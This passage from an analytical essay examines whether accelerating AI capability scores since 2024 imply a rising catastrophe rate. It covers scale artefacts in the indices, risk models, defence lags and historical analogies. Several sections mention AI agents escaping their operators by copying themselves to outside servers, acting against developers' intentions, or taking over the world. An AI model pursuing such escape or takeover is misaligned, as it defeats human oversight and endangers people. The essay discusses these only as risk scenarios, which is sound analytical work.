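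The units of such indices come from a statistical model. In the version Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)). Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each extra unit of ability adds the same amount, a_j, to the log-odds of a correct answer to question j. The unit has this meaning only within this formula, because someone could stretch one end of the ability scale, adjust the formula to match, and get exactly the same predictions.

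However, a smooth rescaling cannot remove a kink. Let y be the score and z = f(y) the rescaled score. By the chain rule, the slope of z is f′(y) times the slope of y. Since y has the same value on both sides of the break, f′(y) cancels out of the ratio of the slopes before and after. If the slope of y changes from 8 to 15, the slope of z changes by the same factor of 1.9 for any smooth, rising f.

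Away from the break, the ratio can take almost any value. The next table compares the original score with two smooth rescalings: exp(0.1y), which stretches the top of the scale, and −exp(−0.1y), which compresses it. Each is multiplied by a constant to match the original at the break.

| Scale | Slope one year before | Just before | Just after | Slope one year after | Ratio across the two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
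| Original score | 8 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Stretched | 3.6 | 8 | 15 | 67 | 19 |
| Compressed | 17.8 | 8 | 15 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

The same history can thus show a nineteenfold speed-up over two years or a slowdown to a fifth of the earlier pace. All three scales show a change at the break, but whether progress was faster or slower afterward depends on the scale, so "twice as fast" has a meaning only once we have chosen one. On the stretched scale, even steady progress of 8 points a year would look five times as fast after two years, though without any kink.

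A rescaling with a kink is more troublesome, because it can create a break in the scores when the underlying progress is steady. If every real gain above a score of 130 counted double, the scores of a steadily improving model series would start rising twice as fast once they passed 130. An index could acquire such a kink when harder benchmarks replace ones that have become too easy, if the few models tested on both don't link the two sets well. Leading models passed 130 on the ECI in mid-2024, so a kink there could have produced that year's break.

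A change in METR's tasks gives an idea of how large these effects can be. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. This made growth appear 22% faster without any change in the models, which is more than half the size of the 40% break that Epoch AI had found with the old tasks. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves used the new tasks and also found an acceleration, but the two sets share many tasks, so this is only a partial check on the earlier result.

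The uneven scale of the time horizon has the opposite effect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of the time humans need. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs far less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

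The best models were in that flat stretch from GPT-4's release until October 2024, which is almost exactly when Epoch AI dates the break. Modest gains in ability would have moved them through it quickly. Each later doubling of the time horizon should have been harder to achieve, yet the doublings came faster. If Fithian is right, the time horizon understates how much progress sped up in 2024.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate records offer a better test of the ECI. A kink in the scale should change the rate of progress for any company's models when they reach a certain score, whatever the date. OpenAI's progress sped up greatly as its models passed 130, but Anthropic's barely changed at that score, going from 11 points a year to 13. Anthropic's progress sped up later, near 150, but OpenAI's did not, although its models had recently passed that score too. There are too few models for a precise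 answer, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the joining of benchmarks explains most of either break.

WeirdML remains the best evidence for the objection. It is a single fixed test, so it doesn't require joining different benchmarks, and it is the only one of the four measures on which progress didn't speed up. Its short record and unusual conditions could also explain the lack of a speedup. The objection would be much stronger if other fixed tests with longer histories showed the same steady trend.

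### Comparing the dates

The breaks in compute and capability came at different times. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, the ECI and the time horizon sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's scores did so in late 2025. The capability series are far too short to show that faster compute growth took fourteen years to affect capability. The standard ECI starts in 2023, Epoch AI's extended version in December 2021, and the time-horizon data in 2019, with GPT-2. AI may well have started improving faster around 2010, for example at recognising images, but none of these measures could show it.

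In the years that both the compute and capability series cover, training compute grew at a roughly steady rate of four to five times a year. If each fivefold increase had kept adding the same number of ECI points, the scores would have stayed on a straight line, but their slope roughly doubled. Developers were therefore getting more points from each increase in compute, and the arrival of reasoning models is the obvious candidate for the cause. For Anthropic's later break, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

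The known breaks therefore include no example of a change in compute followed by a change in capability. No capability series covers the 2010 break in compute or the slowdown in the largest training runs after 2018, which came before the time-horizon data begin. The capability breaks of 2024 and 2025 have no matching break in training compute.

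## How the rate of catastrophe could depend on capability

We need an account of how the rate of catastrophes depends on capability before we can say what the faster rise in capability scores since 2024 means for that rate, because the scores don't measure the probability of catastrophe. One way to build this account is to trace a harmful event step by step from its origin. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps such pathways for several kinds of catastrophic risk, meaning risk of harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order.

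Multiplying the steps gives a simple model:

rate = occasions per year × chance that an occasion reaches a dangerous stage × chance that defences then fail

An occasion might be a group's attempt to make a biological weapon, or a large deployment of agents that could escape their operators' control. Suppose there are 100 occasions a year, each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of reaching a dangerous stage, and defences then have a 1-in-10 chance of failing. The rate is 100 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.001 catastrophes a year, or one per thousand years on average. These numbers are invented, although researchers have measured parts of this process for computer attacks and biological weapons.

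Now suppose better models double the number of occasions and make each one ten times as likely to reach a dangerous stage. The rate becomes 200 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.02, a twentyfold rise. If the same models also help defenders, so that defences fail one-twentieth as often, the last factor falls to 0.005 and the rate returns to 0.001.

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the rate. Someone who doesn't know how often defences fail can still work out how much the rate has changed, but only if they know the ratio by which each of the three factors changed. A benchmark gives information mainly about the second factor and a count of running agents mainly about the first, but neither gives much information about the third.

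The third factor, the chance that defences fail once an occasion has become dangerous, is also easy to measure wrongly because such occasions are not typical. Defences might stop nine in ten ordinary attackers but only half of the few who are skilled enough to make an occasion dangerous. In the first example, the rate would then be 0.005, five times the figure calculated from tests against ordinary attackers.

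A large change in the danger from AI can also make a much smaller proportional difference to the overall catastrophe rate. Steinhardt's historical rate for events that kill 1% of humanity within a decade was about 0.02 a year. Adding an AI risk of 0.001 a year raises the total by 5%. If the AI risk rises twentyfold, the total roughly doubles.

### Four shapes of dependence

The factor model doesn't specify how the factors respond as capability rises. Four simple assumptions about this response lead to very different conclusions from the same capability series. In the examples below, the rate of catastrophe starts at 0.001 a year. Growth on a capability index speeds up from 8 points a year to 15, which is close to Epoch AI's first estimate for the 2024 break. Everything else in the examples is invented.

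In the proportional case, each point of capability adds the same amount to the rate, such as the 0.0001 in the earlier example. A slope break in capability then produces a slope break of the same relative size in the rate, with no sudden jump. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a similar case, in which the risk of extinction rises with consumption, so faster growth driven by AI makes the risk rise faster.

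The units of capability indices are partly arbitrary, so it is as reasonable to assume that each point raises the rate of catastrophe by a fixed percentage as by a fixed amount. If the rate doubled with every ten points, it would double every 15 months at the old pace of capability growth and every 8 months at the new one.

Some dangers may instead have a threshold. An AI system that can do only nine of the ten things needed to copy itself to outside servers and stay there cannot escape that way, however much it improves at those nine. If the threshold is 30 index points away, AI reaches it in 3.75 years at 8 points a year and in 2 years at 15. The break in slope doesn't affect the rate of catastrophes at first, but it makes the rate jump 21 months earlier. Two years without a catastrophe after the break would therefore not be evidence that the danger was absent.

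The effect of the earlier date depends on what happens afterwards. If the rate jumps to 0.02 at the danger point, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is about 12% at the slower pace and 15% at the faster one. The difference would be much larger if defenders needed those 21 months to prepare.

Nobody knows where such thresholds are. If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 60 points, the chance of crossing it within a year is 13% at the old pace and 25% at the new one. A careful forecaster would therefore raise their estimate of the rate as soon as progress sped up, much as in the proportional case, even though the true rate would stay flat until capability crossed the threshold.

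The rate can also level off because something other than capability is scarce. Perhaps few people want to kill on a massive scale, and once AI gives them all the help they can use, better AI adds little. A slope break in capability would raise the rate noticeably on the early, steep part of the curve but barely change it near the ceiling.

Fourth, defence could offset the danger, as sceptics say happened with several older technologies. Suppose every ten-point gain in capability doubles the number of occasions that reach a dangerous stage and halves the chance that defences fail. The two effects cancel however fast capability grows, so the break in the capability trend doesn't change the rate of catastrophes.

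Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and small departures from it have large effects. If defence failures halve only every 20 points, the rate of catastrophe doubles every 20 points, which takes two and a half years at the old pace of AI progress and 16 months at the new one. If defence failures halve every 8 points, the rate of catastrophe halves every 40 points, and the acceleration in AI makes it fall faster, with each halving taking under three years instead of five.

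| Shape | Invented rule | Rate after 3 years at 8 points a year | Rate after 3 years at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Each point adds 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 0.0055 |
| Threshold | Jumps to 0.02 after 30 points | 0.0010 | 0.0200 |
| Levelling off | Ceiling of 0.0015; every 10 points close half the remaining distance | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |
| Offset by defence | Gains in attack and defence cancel | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

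The capability series is the same in all four rows, so more work on benchmarks could not show which row is right. The relationship with capability may also differ from one danger to another. The danger from help with designing weapons could rise only once capability passes a threshold and level off soon after, while fraud might rise roughly in proportion to capability.

### Risk per year and risk per advance

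In all four shapes, the rate depends on how capable AI is at the time, but it could also depend on how fast AI is advancing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. For example, EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

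Suppose that each new point of capability carries a one-off 0.0001 chance of catastrophe. Advancing 30 points then carries a total chance of about 0.003, whether it takes two years or almost four. But the yearly rate rises from 0.0008 to 0.0015 as soon as progress speeds up from 8 points a year to 15. So for a step risk, a slope break in capability causes an immediate level break in the catastrophe rate, without changing the total risk of reaching a given level of capability. This is the most direct way the measured breaks could already have changed the rate. Steinhardt's suggestion that catastrophes might arrive at a steady rate per step of technological progress fits this pattern.

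EA Forum calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself. If so, waiting adds little risk, and any preparation in the meantime helps.

AI probably carries both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a single AI company, assigns step risk to training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows. A finished model carries state risk, because every month of use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. A published model that helps people make weapons would also carry state risk, since somebody can try again each year until defences improve.

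Gan's scenario shows how much depends on the mix. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, judges that this would take 18 months at full speed. Its worked example puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI during that time at 75%. This figure is an illustrative judgement, and nobody has estimated it from data. A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, since 1 − e^(−1.39) is about 0.75.

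If developers took 36 months and defences got no better in the extra time, the chance of catastrophe from a pure step risk would still be 75%, with half as much danger in each month. With a pure state risk, the total hazard would double to 2.77 and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 94%. If developers instead finished in nine months, the chance would fall to 50% for the state risk and stay at 75% for the step risk. In this example, slowing down reduces the overall danger only if something useful happens in the added time, such as an improvement in defences.

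### Why faster progress can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed the state-risk case into a general argument for faster technological progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, a far narrower class of events than Steinhardt's.

Their simplest model makes the yearly risk δ depend only on the level of technology, A. The total risk X is the sum of the yearly risks over all future time, and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−X). Since technology passes through each level once, one can also add up the risk level by level:

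X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at A) dA

The formula divides by speed because the time spent at each level is one over the speed. Moving faster through a range of levels therefore reduces the risk from that range, however dangerous the levels are.

In an invented example, a world spends 20 years at a risk of 0.1% a year, then 20 years at 0.4%, and is then completely safe. The yearly risks add up to 0.10, which gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. At double speed, each period lasts ten years, and the chance falls to 4.9%. But in years 11 to 20, the yearly risk is four times higher in the faster world, so anyone who compared the two worlds in year 15 would conclude that speed had made things much worse. Accumulated risk is also higher in the faster world from year 11 until midway through year 28, so someone who cares mostly about the next two decades would have reason to prefer the slower one.

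The authors get a similar result from a fuller simulation, in which the yearly risk today is 0.1% and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. In it, a sudden leap of ten years' worth of technological progress immediately raises the yearly risk by 22%, to about 0.12%, but also raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten risky years. They chose the parameters so that risk would peak about 25 years from now, so the example illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast.

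Unless the yearly risk of existential catastrophe eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, such a catastrophe is certain in the long run. A temporary acceleration in technological progress cannot change that, but a permanent one sometimes can, by making the decline fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect risk to decline because richer societies have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, and so will pay more for safety. Risk would first rise with technology and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do with economic growth. In their model, survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption shrinks fast enough as people get richer and governments make sensible trade-offs between consumption and safety, though governments need not care much about the distant future.

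According to *Summary*, an online account of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of this argument tied risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology directly, and its authors believe it withstands his criticism. They still call for research on how far real safety policy falls short of the ideal.

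A limitation that matters more for AI is that the result applies when every technology and policy that affects risk speeds up together. The paper includes a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances. Danger at time t is proportional to (1 + t)^k × 1/(1 + t)², where the first factor is the effect of technology and the second is the effect of safety measures. If k is below 1, total risk is finite and survival is possible, but if k is above 1, catastrophe is eventually certain.

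With an invented starting risk of 1% a year, slow technology (k = 0.5) gives about a 2% chance of catastrophe over the first century, and fast technology (k = 1.5) gives about 17%. The acceleration in AI may be closer to the fast case than to the balanced one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a self-sustaining acceleration more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones, with breakthroughs in mathematics and chemistry but slow progress in messier fields. If messy tasks such as passing laws and preparing hospitals stay slow while the design of dangerous molecules speeds up, the theorem for balanced progress gives little reassurance.

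The effect of speed on step risk is less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that yearly risk grows with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without a policy response, total risk then varies with speed to the power ζ − 1, because faster progress also means less time at each level. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of progress.

| ζ | Yearly risk at a given technology level | Total risk over a given range of technology |
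|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| 1 (pure step risk) | × 2 | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

At ζ = 1, each new technology is like a draw from Bostrom's urn, which contains a few deadly balls. Drawing faster brings a deadly ball sooner without making it more likely that one is ever drawn. ζ exceeds 1, and total risk rises with speed, only if experiments are more dangerous when people run many at once. Even then, a good policy response can lower the total risk, because a society facing several risks at once has more reason to pay for protection. For instance, monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether it guards against one risky experiment or ten.

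The revised paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), keeps most of this conclusion. It concludes that the speed of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this speed can be finite, because faster growth can reduce state risk while increasing the risk from experiments. The paper therefore does not support unlimited acceleration in every case.

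Whatever the value of ζ, forecasting the number of catastrophes next year is separate from judging whether faster AI is good for humanity. A rise in the yearly rate is a reason to revise an old base rate even if it comes with a lower total. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many assumptions, he now favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

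### When defences need time to adapt

The strongest argument that rapid AI progress is dangerous in itself is that people need time to respond. AI Impacts compares this to stopping a car. Even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to react, and the car travels a distance equal to its speed times the driver's reaction time before the driver responds.

The same arithmetic applies to capability. If defences always take D years to adapt to a new level of AI, today's defences suit the AI of D years ago. When capability grows by v points a year, the unprotected gap is

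gap = v × D

With a hypothetical delay of two years, the gap is 16 points when capability grows by 8 points a year and 30 points when it grows by 15. When growth speeds up from 8 to 15 points a year, the gap widens gradually, reaching 23 points after one year and 30 after two. If the catastrophe rate depends on the gap, a slope break in capability raises the rate over two years, and the rate then stays at the higher level.

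Some of this delay is probably hard to shorten, because legislatures need time to pass laws, hospitals to replace vulnerable software, and factories to make protective equipment. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a formal case for letting a technology spread slowly, partly because this gives institutions, legal rules and technical fixes time to develop. In its model, harms can also become harder to fix as the technology reaches a larger scale, so restraining it later can make them slower to repair. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

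Faster progress also reduces what people can learn from small accidents. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as saying that if little calendar time passes between the first significant warning and the arrival of highly capable agents, there will be less time for the warning to inform research and decisions. If a warning took two years to change practice, AI would advance another 30 points in that time at the faster pace, and the warning might then apply to systems that nobody uses any more.

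Faster progress raises total risk only if the rate of catastrophe grows more than proportionally with the gap. If the rate is proportional to the gap, which is the ζ = 1 case, doubling the speed doubles the yearly rate but halves the time spent on each stretch of capability, so the total is unchanged. The rate could grow faster than the gap if the people who respond to emergencies can handle one new threat at a time but not three. If the rate were proportional to the square of the gap, going from 8 points a year to 15 would multiply the yearly rate by 3.5 and the total risk by 1.9.

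The main reply is that AI can also shorten the delay. If progress speeds up to 15 points a year, defenders would have to cut their response time from two years to just under 13 months to keep the gap at 16 points. AI could find flaws in software, design vaccines and test other AI systems, and the acceleration that creates the dangers would also speed up this work. Giving defenders access to a new model three months before everyone else would also shorten their effective delay by three months.

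However, speeding up one part of a response helps only until another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the two-year delay consists of one year of research and one year of putting the results into use. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the delay falls to 1.1 years and the gap at 15 points a year is 16.5 points, almost the same as before the break. But if progress then doubles to 30 points a year, the gap can't fall below 30 points without faster adoption, even if the research takes no time.

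Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. It recommends removing the bureaucratic obstacles that make advanced AI hard to use in government, and starting work early on institutions for problems that don't exist yet. These steps would be unnecessary if defence automatically kept pace with technological progress.

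How fast defence improves also depends on the resources people devote to it. In Gan's scenario, a regulator caps the risk at close to 1% a month, and without new protection the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap. Meeting the cap requires halving the risk about 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The company would reach the final model in 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows at most 12 months of delay in case a rival catches up, so the company has at most 30 months. It can meet the cap in that time only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and even that may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to build the model.

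In this model, defence can improve a great deal without any slowdown in capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers moving computing power from paying customers to safety research, mostly early on, while capability research continues on its original schedule. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Slowing capability research would give safety work more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it would also prolong exposure to existing models.

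The results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with those of a few years earlier. Gan thinks this is a reason for optimism but doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

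## Past technologies in which capability jumped

Nobody has measured how fast defences against AI will improve, but people have experience of sudden jumps in other technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the fullest statement of the sceptical case, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly.

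### From capability to harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks mostly measure progress in AI methods, which is the first of many steps from capability to impact. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, and one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the illness. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

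Reasoning models probably account for much of the 2024 break in capability scores, but few people used them at first. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried one on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The rate of harms that depend on ordinary people using the best models could therefore hardly have broken at the same time as the scores.

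A capable system also needs power, by which Narayanan and Kapoor mean the ability to change its surroundings. A model with the skills to empty a bank account can't do it without access to the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to grow indefinitely, and hope instead to limit the power AI systems have. Engineers can already do this in many ways, such as giving a program only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, or stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

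In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts doubts that intelligence alone brings much power. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is powerful because of what other people have discovered, built and agreed to trade. An AI system somewhat smarter than any person would likewise be far less powerful than the Manhattan Project, which needed about a hundred thousand people for several years. If AI systems own nothing and earn no wages, the profits from their work go to their owners.

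Grace adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Audiences soon become more resistant to better advertisements, and brilliant AI prosecutors would face AI defence lawyers of similar ability. People may also refuse to give important jobs to systems whose goals they can't verify. She points out that the basic argument for AI catastrophe applies almost word for word to corporations. They pursue their own goals and can do things no individual can, yet people have so far kept them more or less under control.

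Most of these arguments concern one system, or a few. Grace says the outcome probably depends on the total amount of thinking AI systems do. If all of them together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they matched a million present-day civilisations, they probably could. Capability scores don't measure that total. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

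Finally, sceptics argue that institutions adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Regulation ended this competition by making companies pay for the harm they caused. Self-driving cars may be following the same path. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes, although three companies are a small sample.

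### What the critics have changed

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) discusses the comparison of AI with normal technology. They say Thompson accepts their view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. They agree that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society withstands successful attacks.

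Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. This is the offsetting described earlier, but it came late, so even in the sceptics' own example a jump in capability raised the rate of harm for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that when self-spreading programs called worms first appeared, the balance between attack and defence was "completely upset" for a brief period, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

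Kapoor and Narayanan also call governments' record on resilience underwhelming and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

Other critics reject more of the argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its theses, including slow adoption, limits on the speed of AI progress, and the claim that people can control AI safely without giving it human values. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes many of the same objections with another year of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster research can't remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory, but they admit in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself recursively. That caveat matters more now than it did in 2025 because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

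### Weapons and battle casualties

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but weapons have the longest record of jumps in capability. Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer and historian, estimated how many tightly packed people each weapon could disable in an hour. A sword scores about 20 on his index, a 1903 rifle about 500, a Second World War machine gun about 5,000, and a small atomic bomb tens of millions.

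Dupuy's index resembles an AI benchmark because it measures performance against a fixed and convenient target, whereas real soldiers spread out. By Dupuy's estimates, each soldier had about 10 square metres of battlefield in antiquity, 200 in the Napoleonic Wars, 2,500 in the First World War and 27,500 in the Second. A shell that hit everyone within 50 metres, an area of about 7,900 square metres, would hit nearly 800 soldiers in an ancient formation, about 40 in a Napoleonic one, about 3 in the First World War and, on average, fewer than one in the Second.

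As a result, average daily casualty rates declined while weapons became far more lethal. The Dupuy Institute's *Dispersion versus Lethality* says that "the reaction has outweighed the increase". Someone forecasting casualty rates from the index alone would have predicted a rise. The Dupuy Institute similarly criticizes US Defense Department models that include the physical effects of weapons but leave out how soldiers react to them.

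Armies sometimes adapted only after terrible losses. About 27,000 French soldiers were killed on 22 August 1914, before the war in the west had settled into trenches. The Institute also leaves open whether dispersion will keep up over the next 50 years as weapons gain range and precision.

Total casualties can also rise while the daily casualty rate per soldier falls. The Battle of Borodino in 1812 lasted a day and left roughly 70,000 men dead or wounded. The Battle of the Somme in 1916 lasted four and a half months and caused about a million casualties. Each soldier at the Somme was safer on a typical day, but the battle involved many more soldiers and lasted much longer. Total harm from AI agents could likewise rise if their number grew faster than each one became safer.

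### Wars since 1945

The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War held several tons of explosive. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one of about 50 million tons. Cities can't spread out the way infantry can, so this jump was a harder test of the idea that people adapt to more powerful weapons.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He built models in which the rate at which wars begin and the distribution of their sizes stay constant, then measured how often the models produced both the violence of 1914 to 1945 and the relative calm that followed. They produced this pattern often enough that the calm could be chance. The calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

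Wars vary enormously in size. Among the larger wars in Clauset's data, a war with ten times as many battle deaths is only about 3.4 times as rare. A few giant wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and long gaps between them are normal. Two world wars in the 122 years from 1823 to 1945 imply a rate of about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 80 years after 1945 is about 27%, so the absence of a third world war is weak evidence that the rate changed.

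Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a different result with the same kind of data. They searched for the date at which the distribution of battle deaths most likely changed, using wars of all sizes, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest. The most likely date was 1950, after which wars tended to be less deadly. The two results could both be right if typical wars have become smaller but the record is too short to show that the largest ones have become rarer.

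Neither study found that wars became more frequent or deadlier after the jump in destructive power. That supports the sceptics, but it leaves open whether nuclear weapons kept the peace, since trade, alliances and international institutions also changed after 1945. It also doesn't show that the world became safer. Suppose nuclear deterrence cut the yearly chance of a world war from 0.016 to 0.005, but raised the expected deaths in such a war from 60 million to a billion. Expected deaths per year would rise from about 1 million to 5 million, and we couldn't tell the two cases apart from a record of 80 years without a world war.

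### Air travel

Aviation is a clearer example for sceptics. Jets made airliners larger and much faster, and annual passenger numbers grew from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. Fatal accidents per flight fell steeply over the same period. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

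Between 1970 and 2019, the number of airline passengers grew about 14-fold and the risk of death per boarding fell about 39-fold. Multiplying passengers by risk gives roughly 900 deaths in 1970 and 330 in 2019, so safety improved faster than traffic grew. Much of that improvement came from studying accidents. Investigators found and published the cause of each crash, and regulators could then require every airline to fix the fault.

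The Boeing 737 MAX is an example in which the fault lay in new software. An automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false sensor readings. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. The second crash happened because the response to the first was too weak, but afterward there were still people alive to make a stronger one, and they had time to do it.

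### Fentanyl

Illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, brought a sharp and lasting rise in deaths. Because a dose is so small, the drug is cheap to smuggle, and a small mistake in mixing can kill the buyer.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 3,100 overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, in 2013. It counted about 19,400 in 2016 and 73,800 in 2022, which is 24 times the 2013 figure. Over the same period, deaths from all drug overdoses rose from about 44,000 to 108,000. This rise was slightly smaller than the rise in synthetic opioid deaths, probably because some of the people who died would otherwise have died from heroin or another drug.

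The rise followed fentanyl's spread through the illegal supply, much as Oklahoma's earthquakes followed the spread of wastewater injection. Chemists had first made the drug around 1960, and doctors had used it for decades before the rise. An outbreak of illicit fentanyl that killed about a thousand Americans between 2005 and 2007 was an early warning. It faded after the authorities closed a laboratory in Mexico, but many suppliers took up production some years later, and closing one laboratory was no longer enough to stop the supply.

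Fentanyl fits part of the sceptics' account, since the capability had no effect until people deployed it. But deployment took only a few years once it began, and adaptation was slow. By the time US overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, synthetic opioids had been involved in more than 400,000 deaths. That toll is far below Steinhardt's threshold for a catastrophe, which at today's population is about 80 million deaths in a decade. Fentanyl therefore shows that the trend in a harm can break upwards after a jump in capability, but it provides little evidence about how often the very largest disasters occur.

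### What separates the cases

The size of the jump in capability doesn't explain why a break in harm followed some jumps and not others. Nuclear weapons brought by far the largest jump, and no upward break in the record of war followed. Fentanyl's 50-fold advantage in potency was much smaller, but overdose deaths did break upward. Four other differences between the cases seem to explain more, though four cases can't show how much each one matters.

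| Technology | Time to adapt | Who holds it | Who suffers when it does harm | Can society survive one large failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield weapons | Often decades | Armies | Soldiers on both sides | Usually |
| Nuclear weapons | A few years | Nine states | Potentially everyone, including leaders | Perhaps not |
| Airliners | Decades | Licensed companies | Passengers, crews and the companies | Yes |
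| Illicit fentanyl | A few years | Many traffickers | Mainly buyers | Yes |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to adapt to AI, as they did with electricity. Factory owners took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories first. Likewise, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old and a poor guide to misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that new AI capabilities now reach users instantly, whereas the internet arrived slowly enough for people to learn about it before they bought a computer. Time to adapt protected users of earlier technologies, and AI users have less of it.

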